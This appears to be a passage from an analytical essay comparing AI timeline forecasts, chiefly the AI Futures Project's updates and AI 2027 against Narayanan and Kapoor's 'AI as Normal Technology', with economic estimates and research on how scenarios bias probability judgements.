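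| April 2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031 | The original models, and especially the gaps between benchmarks and real work |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder | New model 2032 | Smaller speed-ups from AI before it can do all coding |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | The new model, adjusted by judgement |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | Kokotajlo December 2030, Lifland January 2035 | The new model, adjusted by judgement |
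| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and the quality of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo end of 2028, Lifland about 2030 | Little change, with coding speed-ups and revenue added as evidence |
| 10 November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027, according to all the authors | Mainly METR's findings at Anthropic |
| 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Mainly METR's findings at Anthropic |

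The new model pushed the forecast for full coding automation back by three to five years, which newspapers reported as a retreat from 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a delay of about three years. AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that such articles compared the old most likely year with the new model's output, and mistook Lifland's inputs for Kokotajlo's views. The objection is correct, although Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

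In April 2026 the forecast dates moved back toward the present. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives some reasons based on data. METR had revised its task suite, newer models had kept to the faster trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. He based this second change on how much Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, not on a measurement.

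### The November 2026 update

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's findings at Anthropic into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI, which puts the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Of their previous forecasts, published less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive (Kokotajlo's) gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

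They now think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. To get there, they extended several trends in simple ways and then returned to the AI Futures Model:

| Method | What it assumes | When an SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Taste keeps improving at the recent pace, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
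| Labour uplift | Employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's index of who does its research keeps rising as it has | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps adding more to research speed than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
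| Filtered AI Futures Model | METR's estimate is correct, and so is the model's structure | February 2027 |

The research taste result is striking because it includes no feedback. If progress continues at the speed of the past year, that is enough to reach an SAR in 2027. However, the result depends on how much better the best researchers' taste is than that of today's AI, which nobody can measure well.

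The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it appears, because Anthropic supplied the automation index and much of the evidence behind the other trends. Employees' estimates of their own productivity have also been too high before. If Anthropic's figures overstate the effect of AI, several of the methods will give dates that are too early.

The filtered model bases its forecast only on simulated futures that contain a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. If the computer simulates 10,000 futures with different inputs, fewer than 400 meet this condition, and half of those have an SAR by February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moves the date later, because in the typical future that meets the first condition, the speed-up was below 1.2 in May and grew faster afterwards.

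Filtering uses the surprise only as information about the world, but the surprise is also evidence against the model. Suppose a reader was 80% confident in the model and thought a speed-up this large would be 30% likely if the model was wrong. Seeing a result that the model gave a 4% chance should lower that confidence to about 35%. The samples that remain after filtering are few and extreme, and they come from a model the reader has good reason to doubt. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

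In the typical surviving future, AI already had the research taste of an ordinary human researcher in September 2026, which can be checked now. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which the group had cited in August, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on verifiable tests of taste. But METR's staff found that none of the new AI tests models designed for them were useful, and Anthropic's employees saw only early signs of AI making important contributions to model training on its own. If AI's taste is worse than the filtered model assumes, the model's February date is too early.

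The whole update also depends on a figure whose basis Anthropic has mostly redacted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosion scenarios who thinks METR's report "is missing too much". A speed-up at the low end of METR's range would have surprised few people and would give little reason to move the forecast for an SAR into 2027.

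### Responsive forecasters or a loose method

Good forecasters change their minds when the evidence changes, and they should not be able to predict in which direction. The authors do well by this standard, since their dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, and they published their reasons each time. Kokotajlo's AGI estimates have also been steadier than the headlines suggest. His 2018 forecasts implied a median of around 2070, but every median he gave between August 2021 and January 2026 fell between 2027 and the end of 2030.

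The size of the changes can also be tested. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027. An SAR is harder to build, so he can't have given it a much higher chance of arriving by the end of 2027. By November he thought an SAR by that date was likely. A forecaster with sound probabilities should go from 10% to 50% at most one time in five. Half of the events that reach 50% will happen, so if more than a fifth of the events first given 10% reached it, more than 10% of them would happen. A single jump of this kind is unusual but doesn't show that anything is wrong.

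The reasons for the changes are more worrying. The authors say that improvements to the model in December 2025 changed their views more than new evidence did. Their forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later, largely because they assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. In November 2026 they were surprised that AI seemed to be speeding up research more than they had assumed. If METR is right, the most important improvement to the model moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo had felt at the time that an automated coder could not be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model because he thought his intuition was probably wrong.

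This counts against the suspicion that the models only restate what their authors already believe, since this model's result contradicted the view of its most confident author. But it also means that one uncertain assumption about speed-ups can move the forecast date by years. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, describes how timelines across the field also shortened in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, then lengthened later that year, and asks how much of this was due to mood. Zvi criticises the November changes for coming late and thinks some people are now overreacting.

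The method therefore gives only a rough date, and the forecast ranges reflect this better than the medians do. In December 2025, Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of the automated coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085. A planner who used that range would have had to change their plans much less in November than one who had planned for 2032.

The filtered model offers the earliest test of the new forecast. If people at the leading companies are still choosing the important experiments in the summer of 2027, its February median will look too early. If they still are at the end of that year, most of the simple extrapolations will look too early as well. The test works only if the companies keep going at full speed, because since August the group's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The pause that the group's members are calling for would therefore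 leave their dates untested.

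## AI as Normal Technology

The AI Futures Project starts from what happens inside AI companies, while Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor start from how long everyone else takes to put a new technology to use. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in the same month that *AI 2027* came out, and it became the best-known scenario of slow change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people in control throughout.

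Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that AI might matter as much as the industrial revolutions, which would make it transformative AI. But he and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff and the picture of AI as something like a separate species.

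"AI as Normal Technology" presents the future it describes as the median outcome but gives no probabilities. It also recommends that governments build up society's ability to absorb shocks, and argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects on society into stages. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, which share the essay's title, give an example of each:

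| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find methods that give AI new abilities | Large language models | Some abilities may need feedback from the real world |
| Product development | Companies turn the abilities into products | An AI code editor | A model can do well on tests and still be unreliable in use |
| Early adoption | People learn to use the products | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Habits and skills change slowly |
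| Adaptation | Organisations and laws change to suit the technology | Extreme personalisation | Many parties have to agree |

Faster invention shortens only the first stage. Suppose the four stages take 2, 2, 6 and 15 years. If AI made invention ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the process would take 23.2 years instead of 25. In reality the stages overlap, and AI could also speed up the later ones, for example by writing the software that connects it to a company's old systems. AI would help less where people disagree about what to change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the mid-twentieth century although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

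"AI as Normal Technology" uses electrification as its main historical comparison. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and left the rest of the building as it was. The large gains came only after they rearranged production to take advantage of a separate motor for each machine. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power had also been slow, raising productivity noticeably only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to make much difference.

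The comparison with electricity is good evidence that reorganisation takes time, but weaker evidence about how long it will take with AI. Electricity required power stations and wires, whereas a new AI model reaches anyone with an internet connection on the day of its release. This shortens early adoption much more than the time organisations need to adapt.

### Why capability might not bring power

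Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system. For example, a bank decides whether an AI can move money, and a regulator decides whether it can prescribe drugs. An AI would not gain either permission by improving its own design. Their argument responds to people who expect a fast takeoff, who often assume that a sufficiently intelligent AI would achieve its goals.

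Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that biology fixes what humans can do. They argue that people owe their abilities largely to their tools, which now include AI, so an AI should be compared with trained people who use AI. In chess, massive computation gives a machine a decisive advantage over such people. They think few real-world tasks are like chess in this respect.

Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected humans for skill at forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that forecasters improve through data, training and simple software rather than evolution, and can already forecast almost as accurately as the available data allow. This answers the point about biology, but how close trained teams are to the limit is an empirical question, and their argument offers a hypothesis without measurements to support it.

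The argument about permissions has a different weakness, which is that people can grant them. Companies and governments do so in the race ending of *AI 2027*, and a firm that refuses may lose to a competitor that agrees. Narayanan and Kapoor are aware of this, and write that the limits on AI "are (and should be)" external, which is partly a prediction and partly advice.

### Predictions and possible refutations

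The AI 2027 team often asks Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, and the two answer that it will be much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 in detail because they think political choices could still lead to very different futures.

"AI as Normal Technology" makes some testable predictions. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It also predicts that humans will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. "Meaningfully" is open to interpretation, but if AI repeatedly won forecasting contests by a wide margin, that would clearly count against the paper.

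Rapid progress on benchmarks would not count against the "AI as Normal Technology" view, since the view concerns what happens after a capability exists. Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay rose when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. They said a breakthrough the next day should likewise not make anyone doubt them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's core thesis is that AI affects society through a long causal chain that people can influence at many points. They describe this as a very weak claim and almost tautological. If so, it can't by itself establish that the effects will take decades, because the steps in a long chain can still happen quickly. Evidence for the timescale has to come from history and from data on adoption.

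According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan earlier gave a more specific test, saying he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. AI assistants now do useful work, but "out of the box" is vague enough that both sides could argue that the outcome supports them.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

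Early surveys cited in Narayanan's slides found that 40% of American adults had tried AI, but that people used it in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. If AI doubled what people got done in those hours, total output would rise by 0.5–3.5%. These figures predate the coding agents of 2026, so they probably understate current use.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services more than doubled, from about 4% in autumn 2023 to just under 10% in summer 2025. The survey counts firms that use AI a little the same as firms that have reorganised around it, so it measures early adoption better than adaptation.

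Large companies seem to be ahead of that average, though not by as much as their resources would suggest. Zvi's *AI #193*, from November 2026, quotes one observer who estimates that around 50% of the 500 largest American companies have adopted AI, with very low spending. Dean Ball of OpenAI reports that he still occasionally meets very large firms that don't use coding agents at all. A European logistics company told the head of another firm that German works councils, which represent employees, prevented it from using AI. These are anecdotes, but the last shows an obstacle that a better model would not remove.

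By contrast, OpenAI's annualised revenue grew tenfold in two years, to about $20 billion at the end of 2025, which suggests that customers find the products useful. But this is only about 0.02% of world output, and even several times as much would be far below 1%. Revenue is also weak evidence of whether customers have changed how they work.

Software is the best place to look for rapid change, because programmers adopted AI early and can distribute their products instantly. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code. He reported that they release software moderately faster than before, but that it is unclear whether users are better off and companies still need engineers. At Anthropic, too, code output has risen far more than the pace at which METR found the company's models improving.

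Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, told a history conference in November 2026 that people were adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". His remarks, published as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, fit most of these figures but fit the revenue growth less well. A doubling of the pace of AI research would also be a large effect in an industry that uses its own products heavily.

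### Research inside AI companies

An intelligence explosion would not have to wait for the wider economy to adopt AI. An AI company can build a model, give it to its own researchers and reorganise their work within months, without persuading any outside customer. If adoption is slow only outside these companies, AI could become superintelligent while most firms are still learning to use chatbots. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

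Narayanan had responded to a similar argument in September, after Anthropic published its index of how much research Claude leads. He argued that people who inferred an intelligence explosion from the index had skipped several steps. Delegating a task to AI is different from automating it, and automating every task is different from automating the whole research process. Even full automation need not speed up progress, and faster progress need not lead to further acceleration.

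He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify. Humans would still do the work between the tasks, which is hard to define but essential, such as noticing that a project addresses the wrong question. On this view, an automation index could reach 100% while people still limited the pace.

His other objection is that researchers can produce more without learning more. He says that by most measures, science as a whole has slowed even as individual scientists have become more productive. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and arrives at similar ideas. Progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so a company may end up maximising whatever it can measure.

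METR's report, which appeared after Narayanan's note, weakens the second objection because METR tried to measure improvement in the models and not just the amount of research. It does not weaken the first, since people at Anthropic still direct the work. Narayanan and Kapoor's study of AI agents attempting open-ended research found weaknesses in creativity and judgement, but Narayanan chooses not to rely on those findings because AI might soon overcome such weaknesses.

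He and Kapoor rely more on bottlenecks outside the AI system. They think that building AI with fully human abilities will require a feedback loop with the real world, which an AI can't speed up by redesigning itself. This is plausible for nursing or diplomacy. But AI research gets most of its feedback from experiments on computers, so in that field their argument depends largely on whether the supply of chips limits research. An AI could therefore become superhuman at AI research, though perhaps at little else, without being used outside the company that built it.

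Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. Narayanan doesn't want companies to attempt the fully autonomous kind. He considers it a better target for regulation than computing power, because full autonomy would remove the points at which people can intervene.

### The common ground with AI 2027

In July 2025 Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop at CSET. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland, and Larsen revised until all of them could sign it. The magazine Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

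The statement's central concept is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything they do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They expect, for example, that automating parts of research will speed up progress, but not dramatically. They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone develops and deploys it within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

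Both sides thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. None would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They also agreed on several policies, including independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and not giving AI control of critical systems. All five considered a secret intelligence explosion dangerous and wanted governments to watch for one.

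Both sides expect ordinary, gradual adoption until strong AGI arrives, so the adoption figures are a poor test of either view. Slow adoption in 2026 is no evidence against *AI 2027*. A better test is whether AI is becoming able to do research without people.

In November 2025, all five agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but a year later Lifland and his colleagues gave AI of roughly this kind a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Weeks earlier, Narayanan had written that he expected no sudden change even if AI could do every task in most office jobs. The two sides now disagree about something the next two years can test. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to publish a book on their view in 2027.

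### From one per cent to thirty

Economists' forecasts differ even more widely. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and a 2023 Goldman Sachs report give modest estimates. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model the arrival of AGI in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes an intelligence explosion in *Situational Awareness* (2024).

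| Scenario | Effect on output | What it assumes about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.93–1.16% higher after ten years, or about 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year | AI makes a limited set of tasks cheaper |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% higher after ten years, or about 0.7 points a year | Businesses adopt AI widely, but people keep working alongside it |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI baseline | Growth accelerates, with no single fixed rate | AI learns to do every human task over about 20 years |
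| Aschenbrenner | Growth of 30% a year or more, enough to multiply output 14-fold in a decade | AGI automates AI research and leads to superintelligence |

The first two rows show what AI adds to ordinary growth, while Aschenbrenner's figure is the total growth rate. This difference in what they measure is too small to matter given how far apart the figures are.

A simple calculation shows how a low estimate arises. If AI makes 5% of all work 15% cheaper, the economy saves 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75% of its costs. Faster adoption could raise the 5%, but the gain stays modest as long as people have to do most of the work. The calculation no longer applies once AI can do nearly all of the work, because a company can then expand its workforce by buying computers.

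*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap between the high and low estimates mainly to the AI capabilities they assume. The high estimates include AGI and recursive self-improvement. The low ones consider only models of roughly GPT-4's ability and assume that slow adoption and limited demand hold back the gains. Readers therefore can't infer from Acemoglu's figure that AGI would have a small effect, or from Aschenbrenner's that AGI is coming.

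Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast only partly fits at the low end of the range. They expect AI to eventually automate most of today's cognitive tasks, just as machines took over most physical ones, and they think their forecast for jobs is bolder than that of most economists who study the subject. But they also expect people to find new work, much of it in controlling AI. Aschenbrenner's growth rate requires AI that can do this new work too.

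## What the cases share, and whether scenarios justify belief

Acemoglu and Aschenbrenner reached such different growth figures mostly because they assumed different kinds of AI. The nine cases also rest on different assumptions, and their authors wrote them for different purposes:

| Case | Purpose | Main assumption | Probabilities | Role of AI improving AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
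| Chalmers's argument | Show that superintelligence would follow from human-level AI | More intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing AI | A few rough ones | The whole argument | A chain of AI designers whose gains shrink quickly |
| Software feedback model | Find the conditions for an explosion | AI does all the research, and returns stay constant | Ranges for *r* | An equation | Progress that slows after full automation |
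| Kilian and colleagues' grid | Explore | Experts' ratings reveal which conditions belong together | Ratings that aren't probabilities | Part of a few of the 14 factors | Very little, though single conditions can fail |
| Five European futures | Test policies | Five storylines cover the main strategic uncertainties | None, on purpose | Varies by scenario | A future unlike any of the five |
| Transformative AGI by 2043 | Predict | All ten steps are necessary | One for every step | Small | Transformative AGI before 2043 |
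| *AI 2027* | Predict | AI soon makes AI research many times faster | In the supplements, not the story | Drives the plot | People still doing the key research well after 2027 |
| METR at Anthropic | Measure | Scores and records reflect real progress | An informal range | The thing measured | Better data, or a repeat that finds no speed-up |
| *What 2026 looks like* | Predict | Language models keep improving with scale | None | Little before the story ends | Events up to 2026, which have mostly supported its technical claims |
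| *AI as Normal Technology* | Predict and recommend | Organisations and laws adapt slowly | None, though it claims to describe the median outcome | Limited by bottlenecks outside the AI | Strong AGI in use within a decade |

Almost any future would fit Kilian and colleagues' grid, so a good fit will give readers little information. A narrative with specific dates is much more likely to be wrong, so its correct predictions are more informative.

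### The assumptions that separate them

Sarma and colleagues trace most disagreement about AGI to three questions, which they call cruxes. One is whether existing methods will reach AGI if companies keep adding computing power and data. Those who think so point out that performance has improved predictably over several orders of magnitude of computing power. Critics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun reply that language models lack a model of the world and the ability to plan. In the strongest version of this objection, today's systems could not invent the designs needed to replace them, so automating research with them would not help. *AI 2027* depends on this objection being wrong. If it were right, the stall in progress described in the European scenario *Plateau* would be a natural result.

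The second crux is how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. Writers often mean different things by a "fast" or "slow" takeoff. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days and moderate if it lasts months to years, so the nine-month takeoff in *AI 2027* is moderate by his definition. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures takeoff by economic output. In his version of a slow takeoff, output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even the four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, far above anything Acemoglu or Goldman Sachs forecast.

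The third crux is how quickly the rest of society would change once such AI existed. Sarma and colleagues think the evidence so far is mixed, and people's own impressions are a poor guide. In a METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial is weak evidence about later tools, but it is a reason to distrust any case that relies on self-reported gains.

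The answers to these questions are largely independent. Someone who expects rapid progress inside AI companies and slow adoption outside them can accept much of what *AI 2027* describes up to mid-2027 and much of what Narayanan and Kapoor write about the economy. Sarma and colleagues note that some people find this combination especially worrying, because outsiders would see little of the progress until the companies decided to release something.

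Several cases also depend on whether companies and governments choose to slow down. A committee vote separates the two endings of *AI 2027*, and a treaty separates *Diplomacy* from *Arms Race*. Better measurements of AI could influence that choice, but forecasters cannot determine from them what people will choose.

### Why detailed stories persuade

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability both that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric means of the estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone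 and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because it requires the suspension as well as an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman, who published the results in 1983, found the same pattern among 245 Canadian students. The students gave a 2.2% probability to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to a California earthquake that caused such a flood. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the finding to futurists, who can make a prediction more plausible but less probable by adding details.

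But the Istanbul result does not show that the detailed scenario misled anyone. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody gave contradictory answers. The group that answered 0.14% may not have thought of Poland. If so, the scenario described a real way the event could happen, and the error was in the 0.14% rather than the 0.47%. A vivid story may lead people to overestimate an event, but a bare question may also lead them to underestimate it, and the experiment can't determine which figure was closer to the truth.

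In other experiments by Tversky and Kahneman, individuals did contradict themselves. They asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. Almost two-thirds gave a higher figure for the second question. When they asked other students how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made the mistake. The rate fell to 11% among students who also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55.

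Readers of scenarios can use this method instead of asking whether a story feels likely. For *AI 2027*, a reader can picture 100 futures and count those in which AI automates AI research by the end of 2027. The reader can then count how many of those futures also include a theft by China, and how many of the futures with a theft end in a committee vote. The count can't rise as events are added, which is easy to forget while reading a story.

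Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Before the American presidential election of 1976, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, found that the students then thought the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win, though they had received no new information about either candidate. Carroll's explanation was that people judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind. Later research found that imagining an event repeatedly strengthens the effect, so someone who spends a year writing a scenario may come to overestimate its likelihood.

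The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises on experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts worked through detailed scenarios for a country's future, then gave a probability for each possible outcome. Exactly one outcome had to occur, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they added up to more. The exercise had the strongest effect on open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters, presumably because they could see how each scenario might come true.

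Rescaling the probabilities to total 100% does not correct the distortion. Suppose an expert gives steady AI progress a 70% chance, an intelligence explosion 20% and a long stall 10%. After reading a good story about each, the expert raises these to 75%, 45% and 30%, which total 150%. Dividing by 1.5 brings the total back to 100%, but the figures become 50%, 30% and 20%. The two less likely outcomes have together gained 20 percentage points, although the expert has learned no new facts. A set of scenarios of equal length, like the five European futures, could easily have this effect.

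These experiments show that finding a scenario plausible is weak evidence for it, even when the person judging it is a professional forecaster. None of them used scenarios about AI, so they don't show how much any of the nine cases has misled its readers.

### False precision

Critics also object to the numbers that accompany scenarios. Future Scouting's *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* argues that the graphs, equations and technical appendices of *AI 2027* give speculation an appearance of rigour, which it calls "mathiness". The charge is partly fair, since titotal showed that the curve on the *AI 2027* website did not come from the published model, and the authors later added a disclaimer about their reliance on intuition.

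The charge that the authors ignored uncertainty is weaker. An author at the AI Futures Project told a reader that the authors had always given probability distributions, with medians later than 2027. The reader answered that 2027 had still become the project's claim to fame. Both were right, and the scenario format is partly to blame. The AI Futures Project admits in its defence of scenarios that a writer can hardly interrupt the story to say that something happens "with 38% probability", so guesses and well-supported claims look alike on the page.

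Critics can be falsely precise too. Future Scouting repeats a calculation by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who gave each of eight conditions in *AI 2027* a 5% chance and multiplied them to get about one in 26 billion. As with the ten steps to 2043, the multiplication is valid only if each 5% is the chance of a condition being met given that the earlier ones were, and several of these conditions would make the others more likely. Even a correct figure would apply only to the complete story, and an intelligence explosion could still happen in 2027 if most of the details were wrong.

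Scenarios without numbers can also lead to unjustified certainty. The Centre for Future Generations presents its five futures as a way to clarify assumptions rather than to predict a single outcome. Its press release, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, supports the claim in its title by noting that every scenario it examined contains significant transformation. But a team that wanted to show that nothing would change could have written five scenarios without significant transformation and claimed the opposite.

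### Self-fulfilling forecasts

A forecast about AI can affect how AI develops, whereas a weather forecast does not affect the weather. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts to Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips and became a target for the whole industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip companies planned their research around the predicted pace, and each feared falling behind competitors that kept to it.

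Forecasts of early AGI could work in the same way by attracting money and researchers, which makes investment harder to use as evidence. The large technology companies' spending suggests that well-informed people expect rapid progress, but Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies spending most are often the ones making the boldest predictions. They may also be spending because they fear a competitor will build AGI first. Anyone who cites the predictions to justify the spending and then the spending to support the predictions is counting the same opinion twice.

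Future Scouting instead accuses *AI 2027* of encouraging fatalism, which could discourage safety research and lead to hasty regulation. It gives no evidence that either has happened. A race is the more plausible danger. If officials in Washington and Beijing both come to believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the other, each has a reason to hurry, even if the belief is false. But *AI 2027* might also frighten governments into the kind of agreement that would prevent the outcome in its "race" ending.

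Forecasters can partly address this problem by stating what response they assume, as the AI Futures Project does when it makes its dates conditional on companies continuing at full speed.

### What writing a scenario can reveal

The main argument for scenarios is that vague ideas often fail when someone tries to describe how they would work. The AI Futures Project gives the example of retraining programmes for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Retraining sounds sensible because past technologies created new jobs for displaced workers. But a scenario writer has to say which jobs the workers move to, and why AI that can do all office work would not soon learn those jobs too. The writer might answer that people prefer human nurses and teachers, but then has to ask whether there are enough of those jobs.

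The goal to "beat China to AGI" has a similar gap. The AI Futures Project quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the winner would do with a one-year lead. The winner could sabotage the Chinese programme, sell China access, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. These choices lead to very different worlds, so a policy of winning the race is incomplete without a plan for using the lead.

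Writing a scenario can also show that a policy misses the main danger. A law that makes AI companies pay for harm might prevent some careless product releases. But in *AI 2027*, the decisive moment comes when a company must choose between using an AI it doesn't trust and losing its lead to China, and the threat of a lawsuit years later would hardly affect that choice. Someone who expects criminals to cause most of the harm can reasonably reject testing the law against this scenario, because the courts would still be working in the future they expect. That person and whoever proposed the test then know that they disagree about the danger rather than the law.

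The test has its own limits. The AI Futures Project advises writers to check that every government and company in the story acts in its own interest. A reader objected that leaders such as Donald Trump don't behave like the rational actors of theory. An author at the project replied that the check is only a sanity test, and that a plan may rely on irrational behaviour if the writer gives a reason to expect it. Another reader pointed out that scenarios often assume someone has the authority to order a pause and enforce it. Adding detail about events doesn't solve this problem unless the writer also explains where that authority comes from.

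Detail also makes criticism more exact. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote down their assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, so titotal could attack it directly. Critics of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could likewise dispute the 16% for running costs. Readers could later compare the 2021 essay and *AI 2027* with events claim by claim, which they could not do with a statement as vague as "AI will change everything."

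These are good reasons to write scenarios, but they mostly concern plans and arguments. A policy is probably bad if it fails in every plausible story its supporters can write, but a policy that succeeds in a story may still fail in practice, as the AI Futures Project accepts. It compares a scenario to a blueprint, which a client should demand before hiring a builder but which does not prove that the builder deserves the job.

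### Whether scenario planning helps organisations

Organisations have used scenarios for over half a century, yet there is little good evidence that doing so improves their decisions. Much of the research consists of case studies of companies such as Shell, or surveys that ask participants whether they found the exercise useful, which people who have spent several days in a workshop may be inclined to say they did.

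A few studies have looked for measurable benefits from scenario planning. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis compared British water companies and IT consultancies in 2001 and found some association between scenario planning and better financial results. They described the work as exploratory, and the association may arise because well-run companies are more likely both to make money and to plan with scenarios. In experiments that Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, people who worked through scenarios tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities afterwards, which is usually an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow.

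In both Schoemaker's and Tetlock's studies, scenarios made people take more possibilities seriously. This helps a manager who is too sure that next year will resemble this one, but it hurts an expert who has to divide 100% probability among a list of outcomes. Organisations therefore have better grounds for using scenarios to prepare for surprises than to estimate how likely those surprises are.

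In wargames about AI that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy advice varied dramatically depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had, according to Sarma and colleagues. This finding suggests that officials should settle those two points before they argue about policy, but it does not show that the officials who took part have made better decisions since.

### The record of forecasting panels

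Forecasting platforms and expert surveys can provide probabilities without relying on scenarios. Platforms such as Metaculus combine the forecasts of many users, and the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. Both methods avoid the influence of a single vivid story. They also produce forecasts that can later be scored for accuracy, at least for questions that resolve within a few years.

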